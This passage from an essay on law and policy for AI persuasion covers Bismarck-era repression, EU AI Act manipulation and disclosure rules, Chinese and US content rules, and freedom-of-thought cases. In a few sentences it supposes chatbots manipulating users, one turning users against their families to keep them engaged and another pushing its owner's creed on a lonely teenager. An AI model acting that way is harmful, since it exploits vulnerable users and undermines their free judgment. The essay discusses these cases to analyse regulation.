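The party lost more than a quarter of its votes in the first election under the law, but in the last it won more than three times as many as in 1878.

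Most historians call the law a failure. Bet On It's *Did Bismarck's Anti-Socialist Laws Work?* disagrees, citing a simple regression in which the party won slightly fewer seats in the law's years than its long-term trend would predict. But seats are a poor measure, because between 1884 and 1887 the party gained over 200,000 votes and lost more than half its seats. The regression also treats 1890 as a year without the law, although the law still applied when the party won its 35 seats that February. If a party's growth speeds up over time, its middle years will fall below a straight trend line with or without repression.

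Bismarck's social policy makes the law's effect harder to isolate. In 1883 he introduced health insurance for blue-collar workers, partly to win them away from socialism. About 35% of them already had insurance, so Kersting could compare constituencies where many workers gained it with those where few did. The Social Democratic vote rose more where more workers gained insurance. Kersting attributes this to the party's response, which was to emphasize reform over revolution and so keep its credibility as the workers' champion.

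The election results therefore show that the law failed to stop the party, but they don't show that repression made it grow. Repression may still have strengthened members' loyalty to each other, as many historians believe. George Strachey, the British envoy in Saxony, gradually concluded during the 1880s that repressing the party was hopeless, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Social Democratic Movement*.

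A government could suppress a doctrine more thoroughly today by making every major chatbot refuse to explain it. People could then turn to models with open weights, as readers of banned books once turned to presses across the border.

### Rules about methods

Laws can instead restrict how AI systems influence people, whatever the message. By December 2026 several such rules applied in Europe and the United States:

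| Rule | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots disclose that they are AI, and AI output carries a machine-readable mark | August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation | July 2025 (voluntary) |
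| New York's law on AI companions | A reminder at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human, and a plan for users at risk of suicide | November 2025 |
| California's law on companion chatbots | Disclosure where users could be misled, a suicide plan, and reminders every three hours for children | January 2026 |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learned to turn users against their families because this kept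 them talking.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, companies that offer chatbots should build in safeguards against such behaviour. Open-source systems are not exempt. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The guidelines call for a narrow reading of the ban because the penalties are so severe. An honest missionary chatbot would be legal. The chatbot in the eight-week stealth experiment would probably be legal too, since it is hard to see how a slight shift in views on basic income significantly harms anyone. The ban is much better suited to dealing with injuries to particular people than with slow changes in what a society believes.

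Judging harm also requires value judgments. If a convert gives her savings to a new religion, her parents may see exploitation where she sees devotion. Courts have dealt with such disputes before. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had given her property to an Anglican sisterhood asked for some of it back after leaving. The sisterhood's rules forbade members to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The English Court of Appeal held that a court could reverse gifts made under such influence, but that this woman had waited too long to ask. The judges considered whether she had been free to get independent advice, and did not have to decide whether the sisterhood's beliefs were true.

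The duty to disclose AI is easier to apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the main disclosure duties began on schedule on 2 August. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

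Disclosure should make it harder for a movement to exaggerate its size by passing off bots as human followers. It does less to limit persuasion. Spiralists knew they were talking to a machine, and in a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford, telling readers that AI had written a policy message did not make it less persuasive. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest only if it has had no human review or editorial control. A founder who edits an AI-written tract and takes responsibility for it could therefore publish it without a label.

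The code of practice comes closer to the subject of ideologies because it lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Its definition includes the strategic distortion of beliefs, as well as behaviour, across large populations. OpenAI signed the code a few months after it dropped persuasion from its own safety framework, so it still has to assess this risk for its most capable models. Meta refused to sign. Signatories must assess the risk, but they propose their own limits and so largely decide how much of it to accept.

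Lawmakers in New York and California were mainly trying to prevent suicide and protect children. The reminders their laws require might interrupt a long conversation with an "awakened" persona, but they don't contradict anything a spiralist believes. The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

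### Rules about content

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the Communist Party's versions of democracy and freedom. A 2024 technical standard set out how to test for this. Companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops companies from having their models refuse everything political.

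Such rules would probably stop a popular chatbot from preaching a new religion, but they would also stop it from helping a reformer whose cause the Party disliked. They would give the government the kind of control over every assistant that earlier governments had over radio, and make the existing doctrine harder to correct.

The US order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed in July 2025, is much narrower and covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. A company that ignores it may lose government customers but breaks no law, and can still sell a socialist or Catholic chatbot to everyone else.

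Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and companies can help show compliance by disclosing their system prompts. This rule applies to hidden slant in any political direction. But the order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists associated ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. It gives no example from the political right, so a company that wants federal contracts can guess which kind of slant officials will look for. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so the order could also affect what other customers get.

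### Freedom of thought and freedom of speech

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars governments from ever restricting beliefs themselves, but sometimes allows them to restrict how people act on those beliefs, for example to protect public safety. It also forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to adopt a religion or belief. More than 170 countries have joined the treaty, but China has signed it without ratifying it.

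Lawyers disagree about whether freedom of thought protects people from influence that falls short of coercion. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, treated protection from manipulation as part of that freedom in a 2021 report. He discussed four signs that influence has gone too far: lack of consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. A user who asks a chatbot to defend a creed has clearly consented. A companion chatbot that pushes its owner's creed on a lonely teenager, without revealing who wrote its instructions, would raise concerns on all four.

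The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction for human missionaries in 1993. Greece had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism after he visited a woman at home to discuss religion. The court separated sharing one's faith from improper methods, such as offering material advantages or putting pressure on people in distress. It ruled for Kokkinakis because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper methods.

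In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech could block many rules on AI persuasion, but courts have not settled whether AI output counts as speech. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and in May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the resulting lawsuit go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not resolve the question.

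The best argument for protecting what a chatbot writes relies on the user's rights, since a model has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The court relied on the readers' right to receive ideas, regardless of what rights the foreign governments that sent them had. Someone who asks a chatbot for a new philosophy could claim the same right.

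The opposing argument is that nobody chose the particular words a chatbot produces, so the company should be liable for them as it would be for a faulty product. This argument is stronger against a company whose model starts promoting a doctrine by accident than against a founder who writes one into the system prompt, because the founder chose the message. American courts may therefore give the most protection to chatbots that were deliberately designed to promote a doctrine.

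### Helping people judge for themselves

Governments can also help people judge doctrines by giving researchers access to evidence. Outsiders know little about what assistants tell people about how to live, because companies hold nearly all the evidence. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to use the EU's Digital Services Act to request internal data from very large platforms and search engines. Lawmakers did not write the act with chatbots in mind, so it covers an assistant only if that assistant counts as a platform or search engine of this kind.

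If researchers had a similar right for all large assistants, they could check whether a model's moral advice changes after an update, or whether the same odd belief is appearing in thousands of conversations. They would need to work mostly with aggregate figures, because people tell chatbots about doubts they have shared with nobody else, and freedom of thought includes the right to keep such doubts private.

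Having many models limits how far one owner's values can spread. Governments can encourage variety by requiring companies to let users move their chat history to a rival, or by paying for public models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights and documented training data. But more suppliers help only if their models give different answers, and by default they often do not.

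AI can also help people deliberate together. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with more than 5,000 people in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how free discussion can lead to agreement.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the draft that would win a vote if these predictions were right. Members then criticise it, the system writes new versions, and the members choose between them.

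Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements took account of minority objections instead of just repeating the majority's view. An online citizens' assembly, with members chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results.

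The 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. The system also does not check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

A group can also agree and still leave a moral mistake uncorrected, especially if the people harmed by the mistake are not in the group. Who takes part therefore matters at least as much as who writes the statement. Whoever controls the model could bias its drafts, and members might accept the result as their own view. A public assembly could reduce that danger by publishing the model's instructions and having members vote on their own drafts alongside the model's.
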